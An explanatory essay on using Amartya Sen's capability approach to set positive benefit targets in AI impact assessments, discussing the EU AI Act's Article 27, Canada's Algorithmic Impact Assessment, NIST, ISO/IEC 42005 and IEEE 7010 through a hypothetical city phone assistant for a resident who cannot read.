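# Using Sen's capability approach to set and measure a positive target in AI impact assessments

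## Resources, functionings and capabilities

The capability approach is a way of judging how people's lives are going, and how good a policy or institution is, by what people are really able to do and be. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, introduced it in 1979. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum and many others have since developed it, and researchers have applied it to poverty, health, education and disability. Some governments and companies carry out impact assessments, which study how an AI system affects people before or during its use. These assessments usually look for harm, but they could also use Sen's approach to test whether the system leaves people able to do more of what they have reason to value.

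AI developers use "capabilities" to mean the tasks a model can perform. From here on, "capability" is used only in Sen's sense, as something a person has, and "AI performance" means what a model can do.

### Equality of what?

Sen began with a dispute over what a fair society should make equal among people. In the Stanford University lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) examined three answers and rejected them all as incomplete. Two compare people by utility, the economists' word for pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. The third compares them by the goods they hold.

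To get the largest sum of utility from a fixed stock of income, utilitarians must give each unit to whoever gains most from it, until the last unit yields everyone the same gain. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose that utility grows with the square root of income. The sum then peaks when the pleasure-wizard has four-fifths of the income and the disabled person has one-fifth. The disabled person would have half the pleasure-wizard's utility if their incomes were equal, but has only a quarter of it after the utilitarian division. Sen's argument requires only that some people may be badly off and also gain little from one more unit of income, because the utilitarian rule then makes their position worse. He did not hold that disabled people always gain less from extra income.

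Under a rule that equalises total utility, this disabled person would receive more income. Sen then supposed that the person was as happy as anyone else, because of a jolly temperament, low expectations, or a religious belief that the disability is a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. Under the same rule, the person would then have no claim to help, despite still being unable to get about.

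The third answer came from the political philosopher John Rawls, who compared people by "primary goods" such as rights, income and the social bases of self-respect. By this measure, a disabled person who holds the same goods as everyone else has no claim to more on account of the disability. Sen thought this was harsh, and that the problem went well beyond disability, since people's needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size. He found an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's framework because it locates advantage in the goods rather than in the relation between the goods and the person.

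Sen argued that all three answers left out whether a person can do certain basic things, such as move about, meet their nutritional needs, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He called these basic capabilities. He also admitted that the idea does not fix how much one capability counts against another, a gap that everyone who uses it has inherited. The weights will depend on the society. His objections to utility and to goods do not depend on these weights, and they would stand even for a reader who rejected capabilities as the replacement.

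### From a resource to a capability set

A resource is a good, a service or a piece of information that a person can use. A functioning is something the person does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. A capability is a real option to achieve a functioning, which requires more than formal freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of getting there.

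A person can have more resources than someone else and still have much worse functionings. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) described two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more food but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. An income survey would rank him higher, but Sen thought it clear that he did not have the higher standard of living.

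Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The usual example is a bicycle, which Sen (1983) used in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* to set out a sequence of four steps. The bicycle is a commodity with a characteristic, transportation. That characteristic gives the owner the ability to move about in a certain way, and moving about may then give pleasure. Sen identified the standard of living with the ability to move. Ownership is a poor measure of it because an owner who cannot ride gets no mobility from the bicycle. Pleasure is also a poor measure, because a cheerful person may be happy without being able to move around at all.

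The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the same bicycle example to distinguish three kinds of conversion factor. Personal factors include the rider's physical condition and whether anyone taught her to cycle. Social factors include whether local custom allows women to ride. Environmental factors include decent roads or paths. Counting the bicycles a programme hands out doesn't measure any of these factors.

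Functionings leave out choice. Sen gives the example of two people who are equally undernourished, one because she is very poor and the other because he is fasting for religious reasons. He could eat, but she could not. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, made the same comparison between Gandhi, fasting against British rule in India, and a famine victim. In both comparisons, the two people have different capability sets. A capability set is all the combinations of functionings a person could achieve, from which they choose one.

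A capability set is made up of combinations of functionings, because a person may be able to achieve either of two functionings but not both together. A poor single parent, for example, may be able to work long hours or give her children the care they need, but not both. Options that a person doesn't take up can also matter. Suppose she chooses one way of life out of four, and the other three then become unavailable. She goes on living as before, but Sen thought it reasonable to say that her standard of living had fallen somewhat.

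The political theorist Susan Okin objected that Sen stretched the word "freedom" to cover good health and nourishment, which are not freedoms in any ordinary sense. Sen answered that being well nourished is a functioning, while the freedom is the opportunity to be well nourished, which a person may decline, as Gandhi did by fasting.

The resources that a capability requires also depend on the surrounding society. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that a European day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Sen concluded that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but relative in terms of resources. Appearing in public without shame is the same capability everywhere, but it requires more resources where the neighbours are richer. Sen also cited an example from an unpublished paper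 by Theo Cooper, in which a child in western Europe might need a television to follow the school programme, while a child in Tanzania did not. Similarly, when a public office moves its forms online, residents need a phone and an internet connection to complete forms they used to fill in on paper.

### A speech assistant for someone who cannot read

The same steps can be applied to an AI system. In an imaginary case, a city gives its residents a free phone assistant that reads photographed letters aloud, answers spoken questions about them and writes down dictated replies. One resident, Rosa, cannot read and gets several letters a year from the housing office.

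The assistant is a resource. Its useful characteristic for Rosa is that it turns print into speech and speech into print, and the relevant functioning is dealing with her own official letters. Reading skill is a personal conversion factor, and hers would prevent her from using a text chatbot. The speech interface removes that obstacle, but she must hear well enough and speak a language and accent that the software recognises. Much also depends on whether she has the phone to herself, whether she can talk about rent arrears without relatives listening, and whether the housing office accepts a dictated letter. The network also has to reach her flat.

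If all of this holds, Rosa now has the capability to deal with her letters, whether or not she uses it. She may still take them to her sister because she likes the visits. Her neighbour, who also cannot read, never opens the assistant because it doesn't recognise his dialect. The usage log would then show zero for both of them, just as a scale can show the same weight for someone who is fasting and someone who is starving. Counting active users would miss this difference, and counting downloads would measure only the resource.

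A person's capability set can shrink even when the assistant works as designed. If the city closes its staffed advice desk once the assistant is running, Rosa swaps one way of handling her letters for another, and her neighbour loses the only way he had. Rosa also hasn't gained the capability of reading, and she will lose her new option if the service ends. How much that matters depends on whether the city set out to help people deal with letters or to help them read.

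### Why satisfaction scores mislead

If the city asked residents how satisfied they are, Sen would distrust the answers because people's wishes and satisfaction can shrink to fit a poor situation. A wish or level of satisfaction that has shrunk in this way is called an adaptive preference. Sen wrote that people whom society has treated badly come to lack "the courage to desire" things that others confidently expect. When such a person does not ask for something, it is probably because she has lost hope and fears disappointment. She might value it highly if she thought about it without that fear.

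Sen accepted that the desires of different people can be compared, but he argued that the comparison is distorted in a predictable direction, because people who have learnt to expect little report contentment with little. Suppose the assistant misreads one letter in three. Rosa, who could not use any of her letters for thirty years, gives it nine out of ten, while a retired solicitor with failing eyesight gives it four. By these scores the assistant serves Rosa better, though she may have far fewer ways of catching its mistakes. Comparing one person's scores before and after using the assistant can also mislead. If the assistant tells Rosa about benefits she could have claimed for years, her expectations may rise faster than her circumstances improve, and she may become less satisfied even though she has more options.

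Sen counted happiness among the things that make a life go well and objected only to using it as the sole measure. He also distinguished satisfaction from a person's considered judgement of her life. She can learn to be content without something she still values, and can say so without contradicting herself. An assessor can therefore discount a high satisfaction score without overruling her judgement. The charge of paternalism applies if the assessor sets aside what she would judge on reflection.

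David Clark surveyed ordinary people in South Africa about what makes a good life, and their answers overlapped with both utility and resources. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark still preferred the capability approach, but he found the distinctions between commodities, functionings and utility less robust than Sen implies. Someone who asks Rosa what the assistant has done for her should therefore expect an answer that mixes all three.

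### Well-being, agency and what capabilities leave out

People also pursue aims that do nothing for their own well-being. Sen uses "agency" for the pursuit of any goals a person values, whoever benefits. *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. Someone who damages her health while winning a fight for a cause has achieved a great deal as an agent but lost well-being. Helping others can sometimes improve the helper's own well-being. If a friend's relief makes her feel better, Sen calls this sympathy and counts the gain as part of her well-being. If helping lowers her well-being on balance and she does it anyway, he calls this commitment, which belongs to agency alone.

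Rosa might use the assistant to write complaints on behalf of her whole building and give up her evenings to do it. An assessor who tracks only health, income and leisure would record a loss, even though she can now do something she values that she could not do before.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised this emphasis on choosing, accusing Sen of an "athletic" picture of the person, in which people fare well only through their own active choice and effort. Pettit (2001) thought the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate. Sen can partly answer it, since his functionings include states such as being free of disease, which other people's work can secure. But an assessor who looked only for new choices would still miss the benefit of a system that detects contaminated drinking water, which protects residents who never make a decision about it. Infants and people with advanced dementia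 cannot make the relevant choices at all, and the usual view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that others have a duty to promote the functionings themselves.

As Sen insisted, capabilities do not cover the fairness of a process. Women tend to live longer than men when both get the same care, so someone concerned only with equal capability for a long life could argue for giving men more medical attention. Sen rejected this because refusing women equal treatment for the same illness is unfair, whatever the effect on life spans. By the same reasoning, an AI system could widen people's options and still decide their cases unfairly, and a capability test would not detect the unfairness.

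### Where Sen and Nussbaum part

Sen deliberately left the approach open. He uses it to compare arrangements and identify which injustices to reduce, and he does not think this requires a picture of a perfectly just society. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities and argues that governments owe every citizen a threshold level of each, but she leaves aside what justice demands above the thresholds. An assessor who follows Sen would compare people's options with and without the AI system. An assessor who follows Nussbaum would first check whether anyone is below a threshold, and would not count a large gain for people already above it as compensation for that shortfall.

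## What AI impact assessments ask for today

Today's official forms for AI impact assessments leave little room to compare people's options with and without an AI system. Most use risk-based evaluation, in which the assessor identifies possible harms, rates how likely and how severe each one is, and names measures to reduce them. Several also include space for expected benefits, and one standard, IEEE 7010, is about measuring well-being. The forms differ considerably in what the assessor must record and in whether the answers have any consequences.

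### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk uses. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

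As of December 2026, nobody has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the legislators agreed to one in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moves the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, but Article 27 does not cover those systems.

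The questionnaire that deployers will fill in is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments on it until 15 January 2027 and seeks deployers willing to try it on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act.

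The draft follows the structure of Article 27, so its main contents are already known. Suppose that a city wants an AI system to screen applications for rent support, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The housing office would have to write down six things:

1. How it will use the system, for example to sort applications before a caseworker reads them.
2. For how long and how often it will use it.
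3. Which people and groups the system is likely to affect, such as applicants and their families.
4. The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. The system might wrongly reject applicants with irregular earnings.
5. How human oversight will work.
6. What the office will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

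Only the fourth item covers the system's effects on people, and it is limited to harm. The office never has to state whether eligible tenants will get rent support sooner, or whether more of them will get it.

Article 27 sets no score or pass mark. The office must do the assessment, notify the authority and update the information when circumstances change. It may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case. Other parts of the Act ban some practices outright and place requirements on the companies that supply high-risk systems, but a worrying answer on the questionnaire does not by itself stop the office from going ahead. ECNL, a European non-profit law centre, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have published a five-phase method that includes a step Article 27 lacks. After rating the risks and choosing safeguards, the organisation decides whether to deploy the system and reports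 publicly on that decision.

Benefit can matter indirectly. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must be proportionate, and it must serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. An office that wants to search applicants' bank records must therefore argue that the search does some good. But it needs this argument only if it limits somebody's rights, so an office with a useless system that limits no rights doesn't have to justify it.

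*Governing AI Through Assessment*, by Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, describes the procedure as risk-based and "ex-ante", meaning that it takes place before use. At that stage the office could set a positive target for tenants' capabilities, but it could only forecast whether tenants would reach it. The office would have to collect evidence later to check whether they had. Article 27 requires an update only when the deployer considers that one of the six items has changed.

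### How assessors rate likelihood and severity

Article 27 does not specify how to rate a risk. Mantelero (2026) gives a detailed method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for researchers who apply for EU funding. The note is designed to fit the AI Act but is not official EU guidance. It follows Mantelero's (2024) work on a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*.

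*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which the assessor considers, separately for each affected right, the probability of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its gravity and the difficulty of repairing it. Probability and exposure determine the likelihood, while gravity and difficulty of repair determine the severity. The ratings are low, medium, high and very high. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free desktop program, released by the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT), that also rates four risk indicators for each right.

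Mantelero's method does not convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights. If the rent-support system posed a very high risk of discrimination and a low risk to privacy, an average would look moderate and hide the discrimination risk. Many company risk registers instead multiply a likelihood score by a severity score, each from 1 to 5. A frequent nuisance (4 × 2) then gets the same score as a rare disaster (2 × 4), although the gap between 2 and 4 may mean something different on each scale. Anyone who adds benefits to a form like Mantelero's must decide whether the rule against averaging also covers benefits. If it doesn't, faster payments to most tenants could cancel out wrongful refusals to a few.

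The Omnibus may make it easier to neglect some rights. Deployers who have already done a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data, can now refer to parts of it or copy them into the new assessment. Rijo reports Mantelero's finding that, in practice, data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights. An office that copied heavily from one could end up with a long assessment that covers data storage in detail but barely addresses housing.

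The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a similar method for rating risks, called HUDERIA. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as voluntary guidance to accompany the Council's AI treaty. Assessors analyse the context in which the system will operate, consult the people it may affect, rate the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and then plan safeguards and remedies. For each risk, they consider how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. The first three are also the criteria that companies are meant to use to judge the severity of a human rights impact under the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights.

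### A score from the Canadian form

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate administrative decisions about the public, in whole or in part. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute 55 of these points, slightly more than the 52 available for the decision's effects on people and the environment.

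The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 62 of them (80 per cent) may deduct 15 per cent from its raw score, but one that earns fewer may deduct nothing. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the project falls into, each covering about a quarter of the range. For example, a raw score of 90 is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts a project in Level III, "high impact". With 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the project is in Level II, "moderate impact".

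The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, such as outside review, human involvement in decisions or senior approval. Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and they publish the final version. Under the form's instructions, an assessor who does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is odd for a risk assessment, because not knowing the answer to a question about risk then counts in the project's favour.

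Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a real project fared. The department pays unemployment benefits and has to recalculate them when new information arrives, which has produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013. It trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or leave unchanged a person's benefit rate. Staff could then close the cases with no predicted change and concentrate on the others. The department used an older version of the form, with about 80 questions, which by the estimate in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* takes at least 35 minutes. The points came from four parts of it:

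| Part of the form | Answers that added points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | Without the system, service would not be timely or efficient (2) | 2 |
| The decision | It concerns social assistance (1) | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2); reversible effects (1); brief effects (1); "little to no impact" on each of five interests (5) | 9 |
| Data | Personal information (4); used in decisions about the same people (2); several data sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); four smaller items (4) | 18 |
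| Raw impact score | | 30 |

The project earned 29 mitigation points, too few for a deduction, so its score stayed at 30. This put it in Level I, the lowest level, where the form requires no peer review and allows decisions without direct human involvement.

More than half of the score came from facts about data. The effects on claimants' rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and on the environment, added five points, one for each answer of "little to no impact". The department's worst case is that the model puts a claimant who is owed a higher rate in the "no change" group. The department reports that the model identifies "no change" claims at a rate of 90 per cent, but it does not estimate how many underpaid people the model would miss. Staff check some closed cases at random, and an officer does the recalculation if a claimant asks about the file. Recalculation on request helps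 only people who suspect a mistake and expect asking to help.

The department also had to describe the system's public benefits in an unscored text box. It wrote two sentences about reducing the backlog and letting officers concentrate on important cases. It gave the same two sentences in answer to five other questions on the form, including why the effects on people's rights would be small. The department rated the system "very effective" at meeting clients' needs, which added zero points. In answer to another question, where it could have given performance targets, it repeated the two sentences and gave no figure.

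The department could have set a useful target by promising that underpaid claimants would get their money a certain number of weeks sooner, then checking this after launch. The model might well achieve this, since it moves those cases up the queue, but the form gave the department no reason to find out whether it did. Even if a weaker answer on effectiveness had added a few points, it would at most have led to a higher impact level and more safeguards.

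### Where benefits already appear

Benefits have a larger place in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Map, an organisation documents the system's potential benefits and the potential costs of its errors, including non-financial costs, and compares both with "appropriate benchmarks". It also records the likelihood and size of each beneficial or harmful impact. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

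Under Manage, the organisation then determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. It also considers alternatives that do not use AI. A team that took these steps seriously could drop a safe system because it did not achieve its purposes. The six items in Article 27 would not lead a team to do this.

How much this helps the public depends on the purpose the organisation chooses. If a city introduces a chatbot to save money by closing its telephone line, the chatbot achieves its purpose when the line closes, even if fewer residents can then get an answer. The framework sets no minimum benefit and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

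ISO/IEC 42005:2025, published in May 2025 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. The assessor describes the system, its data, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and the people with an interest in it, then records the benefits and harms those people can reasonably expect. An annex provides a taxonomy of both. The standard also advises organisations to set thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses, so that some systems get closer scrutiny or do not go ahead. These thresholds address possible harm, and the standard has no equivalent for a system with too little benefit.

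HUDERIA has an early step that could exclude a useless system. While analysing the context, the assessor makes an initial judgement about whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem. The assessor could conclude that a city should hire two more advisers instead, but the guidance is not binding and sets no minimum number of people the solution must help.

NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC standard give assessors a good reason to record benefits as well as harms, and a place to do so. But none of the documents described here obliges an organisation to stop if the assessor enters "none" under benefits, and people disagree about whether it should have to.

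### IEEE 7010 and the measurement of well-being

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that writes technical standards, took a different starting point in IEEE 7010-2020, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. IEEE 7010-2020 recommends that developers measure whether people's lives improve or get worse, and use the results to change the system.

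The assessment has five activities. First, a team works out who the users and other affected people are and how the system might affect them. Second, it chooses a set of well-being indicators, which the standard calls a dashboard. Third, it plans and carries out data collection. Fourth, it analyses the data and uses the findings to improve the system. Fifth, it repeats the process while the system is in use.

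The indicators cover twelve domains: satisfaction with life, affect (people's everyday feelings), psychological well-being, health, education, work, economy, community, culture, government, human settlements (including housing and transport) and the environment. The standard takes its indicators mostly from established surveys and official statistics, so that a team can compare its results with national or international figures. Some indicators are subjective, such as a person's rating of her life on a scale from 0 to 10, and others are objective, such as household income or life expectancy. Teams may choose the indicators that suit the system.

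For Rosa's phone assistant, the city might choose to measure stress, loneliness and trust in public services. It would ask residents about these before the launch and again six months later. If stress about official letters fell sharply, the city would have a better reason to keep the assistant than any answer under Article 27.

The indicators do not quite measure capabilities, however. Household income is a resource, good health is a functioning, and life satisfaction is open to Sen's objection about adaptive preferences. A resident may be less stressed because she can now deal with her letters, or because she has stopped opening them. To tell which, the city would have to ask what she could do with a letter if she wanted to, and few of the standard's indicators cover such options.

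A single AI system also has little effect on broad indicators. A phone assistant will hardly change a city's life expectancy, and any change would have many other possible causes. Narrower questions avoid some of this difficulty, but their answers can't be compared with national figures.

IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard, provides a way to collect the evidence for a positive target, but the organisation has to set the target and decide what happens if the system misses it. A team can follow every step, find no improvement in any of the twelve domains, and still release the product.

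### Three cases that a harm-only form cannot tell apart

Rosa's assistant would probably not require either the European or the Canadian assessment. It reads and writes letters but makes no decisions about its users, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act or as an automated decision system in Canada. Suppose the city fills in the six items of Article 27 anyway.

In the first case, the assistant recognizes only the standard form of the language. When it can't recognize what someone says, it reports the failure and deletes the recording. Residents who speak a dialect give up after two attempts and take their letters to the advice desk, as before. The privacy protections work and the assistant gives no bad advice, but nobody is better off.

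In the second case, the city buys an assistant that has the same protections and also understands the local dialects. Four thousand residents who used to depend on relatives can now deal with their own letters. On the form, this assistant looks the same as the first one, or slightly worse. Mantelero's method counts how many people a harm could reach, and far more people would be exposed if this assistant misread a letter, so an assessor who recorded only harms would rate it below the assistant that nobody uses.

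In the third case, the city worries about misread letters and cancels the project. Article 27 applies to organisations that are about to deploy a system, so the city has nothing to assess and has complied fully. If the city has no advice desk, Rosa keeps missing the housing office's deadlines. A list of the assistant's risks will not include this harm, because the assistant did not cause it.

The Canadian form does include a question about the consequences of not deploying a system. In the unemployment benefits project, the department answered that without the system it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient way, and this added two points to the impact score. The harm from not deploying the system therefore counts towards the risk of deploying it. This may be sensible, since a service that depends on a system will suffer more if the system fails. NIST's comparison with benchmarks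 could work better for Rosa's case if the city chose her present situation as the benchmark, but the framework leaves that choice to the city.

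## Whether an assessment should require benefit as well as safety

An assessor who wants to turn down the phone assistant that nobody can use has to give a reason, because the assistant does almost no harm. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offered a reason that they thought should be axiomatic. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and build on Sen and Nussbaum, and they treat some benefit as a necessary condition for using AI responsibly. The argument has three steps:

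1. Every AI system costs time, effort and money, and brings some harms that nobody can remove entirely.
2. Only a benefit to the people the system affects can justify these costs and harms.
3. An assessment that never tests for benefit therefore cannot justify deployment.

AI systems take money and effort even when they provide no benefit. The city paid for the useless assistant, and each resident who spoke a dialect wasted two attempts on it.

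Deciding who must benefit is harder. London and Heidari pointed out that a company can profit from an AI product that doesn't do its stated task and helps none of the people it affects. If the seller's profit counted as a benefit, any profitable product would pass. But an assessment can't require every affected person to gain. A fraud detector may protect the fund that pays all tenants' rent support and still do nothing for an honest tenant it wrongly flags. The benefit has to reach the affected people as a group, and the assessor must look separately at those who lose.

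Somebody has to check for benefit, but it doesn't have to be the person who assesses the risks. A city council could do it when it approves the budget. The impact assessment is a practical place for the check because the assessor already has a list of the affected people and a description of how the office will use the system.

London and Heidari found it surprising that roughly half of the frameworks for ethical AI don't mention beneficence, the moral idea of doing good to others. Their figure comes from a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. The review predates the AI Act and NIST's framework, so the figure is a poor guide to today's documents, several of which have a space for benefits. It also covers only mentions, and a guideline can mention beneficence without requiring anyone to demonstrate it.

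### Three strengths of target

A requirement of benefit can be weak or strong. For the system that screens applications for rent support, a regulator could ask the housing office to do one of three things:

- Report benefits. The office writes down who should gain from the system and how. It may write "nobody" and go ahead.
- Show some benefit. The office must produce evidence that tenants have a real option they would lack without the system, such as getting support before they fall into arrears. Any genuine improvement is enough.
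- Reach a set level. The office must get support to, say, 95 per cent of eligible applicants within two weeks, and must change or withdraw the system if it fails.

The argument from costs supports requiring a benefit large enough to justify the system's costs, so the target should rise with the risk. An unsupported statement of benefits cannot justify any costs. "Some benefit" is not enough if the system does serious harm, because saving each tenant five minutes would not justify getting one of them evicted. A fixed figure such as 95 per cent needs a separate justification. For example, a law might entitle tenants to a decision within two weeks, or the regulator might accept Nussbaum's view that governments owe everyone a threshold level of the central capabilities.

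### Who asks for more than safety

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) devoted its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, to AI. In the overview, UNDP criticizes policymakers for focusing too much on risks and neglecting "possibilities for people". UNDP's goal is the same as Sen's, that people should be able to live lives they value and have reason to value. It projected that the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, would rise in 2024 by the smallest amount in 35 years of records. The gap between the countries at the top and the bottom had widened for four years. An AI system that merely avoided harm would not improve either trend.

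UNDP also warned about what the economist Daron Acemoğlu calls "so-so AI", which can replace workers without raising productivity. Such a system could pass a safety check. Most of UNDP's remedies are for governments. It wants them to promote AI that complements workers, steer innovation towards social needs, and invest in education and health. Its call for new benchmarks of what AI contributes to human development comes closest to an impact assessment. But a benchmark usually tests a model in general, so a model with an excellent score would still be useless to Rosa's neighbour if the city's version didn't recognise his dialect.

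In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024; published in *AI and Ethics* in 2025), Allen, Hubbard and colleagues objected to governance that is "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending". Their first proposition is that technology ought to advance human flourishing, which they think requires autonomy. Autonomy includes negative liberties, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and positive liberties, such as a share in governing one's community. They argue that existing protections mostly cover the negative liberties. In the rent-support case, an assessor would check for discrimination but probably wouldn't ask whether tenants had any say in how the office uses the system.

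Allen and her co-authors want officials to make technology companies say whether their products advance flourishing, which is close to requiring companies to report benefits. Beyond this, Allen and her co-authors rely heavily on public investment and do not propose a minimum benefit that each product must reach.

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) apply the idea to the design of a single system. They define AI ethics as the study of how AI tools affect Nussbaum's central capabilities, and they mainly ask which conversion factors a person must have to benefit. Their example is a health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which used health care spending as a stand-in for medical need. People without insurance or a nearby clinic may spend little however ill they are, and the algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally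 sick White patients. It predicted spending well for both groups, so checking only those predictions would have missed the problem.

Ratti and Graves then imagine a company that uses AI to choose which diabetes patients should receive prepared meals. If the developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, homeless patients cannot benefit. The audit is voluntary and internal, has no pass mark, and ends with a discussion of how to improve the design. Ratti and Graves call a tool ethically controversial when it affects capabilities negatively. A tool that did nothing for anyone would therefore not count as controversial, which is odd because their audit begins with who can benefit.

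### Whose choice?

Juan Grigera, who studies technological change at King's College London, criticised the UNDP report in the journal *Development and Change*. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 1 December 2026) summarises his criticism. Grigera credits UNDP with rejecting the idea that technology remakes society regardless of what people want. But he objects to its use of the word "we", because UNDP writes as if humanity made choices about AI together, when a worker dismissed by an algorithm has no part in the decision.

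Grigera supports this with figures, some of them from the UNDP report itself. One manufacturer produces 92 per cent of AI training chips, and three firms control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market. He also found that "AI" is the grammatical subject of a sentence about twice a page in the report, while the firms behind it get passing mentions at most. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made a similar complaint about the definition of AI in another UN report.

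UNDP gave some attention to power, acknowledging in its overview that only a few voices hold power over AI and that most people face take-it-or-leave-it terms. Its later article, *Where the AI arc bends*, is partly about whose needs come first and who can influence outcomes. Grigera's point still matters for anyone who writes a positive target, because "society should benefit" doesn't identify who is responsible if society doesn't benefit. The target has to name the organisation that chose it and the one that must act if the system misses it.

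He also distinguishes AI that widens a worker's discretion from AI that narrows it. An architect may use generative software to test more designs, while a council officer who used to draft replies to residents may end up approving replies written by a machine. An assessor of the rent-support system should therefore count the caseworkers among the affected people, because a system that pays tenants faster could also make the caseworkers' jobs worse.

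UNDP cites radiology as evidence that AI can complement workers, since demand for radiologists remains high even though AI reads scans well. Grigera attributes the demand to limits on training places and to staff shortages. If he is right, the example shows only that radiologists kept their jobs while AI spread, not that AI was the reason. He adds that cancer screening in poor countries is mainly short of scanners, maintenance and trained staff. In Sen's terms, these are conversion factors, and without them patients would not benefit even if the AI read every image correctly.

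### Is failing to help as bad as doing harm?

Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes the philosopher Bernard Gert's view that helping is only an ideal unless a person's role makes it a duty. Most moral philosophers accept general duties both to help and not to harm, but failing to help rarely justifies legal punishment. On this reasoning, a regulator may stop a harmful system but has much weaker grounds for stopping a useless one.

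London and Heidari can answer this objection, because their argument places a condition on those who choose to deploy AI. Medical research offers a precedent. The Belmont Report of 1978, the basis of American research ethics, holds that the risks to research subjects must be reasonable in relation to the probable benefits. Researchers don't have to run a trial, but if they do, they must show that it is worth the risk. This precedent gives more support to a target that rises with risk than to a fixed one. The report also allows benefits to the wider public to count, so it doesn't establish that the people who bear the risk must gain.

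A condition on deployment doesn't help Rosa if the city cancels the assistant. Criticising the cancellation requires showing that the city has a duty to help her. Gert's exception for roles might establish that duty, since a city's social services exist to help residents. The case is stronger if Rosa could lose her home and the city could prevent it at little cost. Even then, the city could fulfil its duty without the assistant, for example by hiring an adviser.

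### May a regulator define a good life?

A regulator who requires benefit must decide what counts as a benefit. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict an adult's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and a regulator who bans a harmless game because it expands no approved capability would break that rule. The ban would be paternalistic because it would override people's choices for their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, almost nobody thinks paternalism is justified unless a person risks a substantial harm or loss and the intervention restricts her as little as possible, and the ban would meet neither condition.

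Sen's distinction between capabilities and functionings answers part of the objection. The city can make sure Rosa is able to deal with her letters while leaving her free to take them to her sister instead. When an office screens every application for rent support, tenants cannot opt out of the system, so a regulator has no choice of theirs to override. The objection is therefore strongest when a regulator sets a required level of benefit for products people use voluntarily, because the regulator must choose both the capability and the level. The objection barely applies to reporting, where the organisation describes the benefit in its own words.

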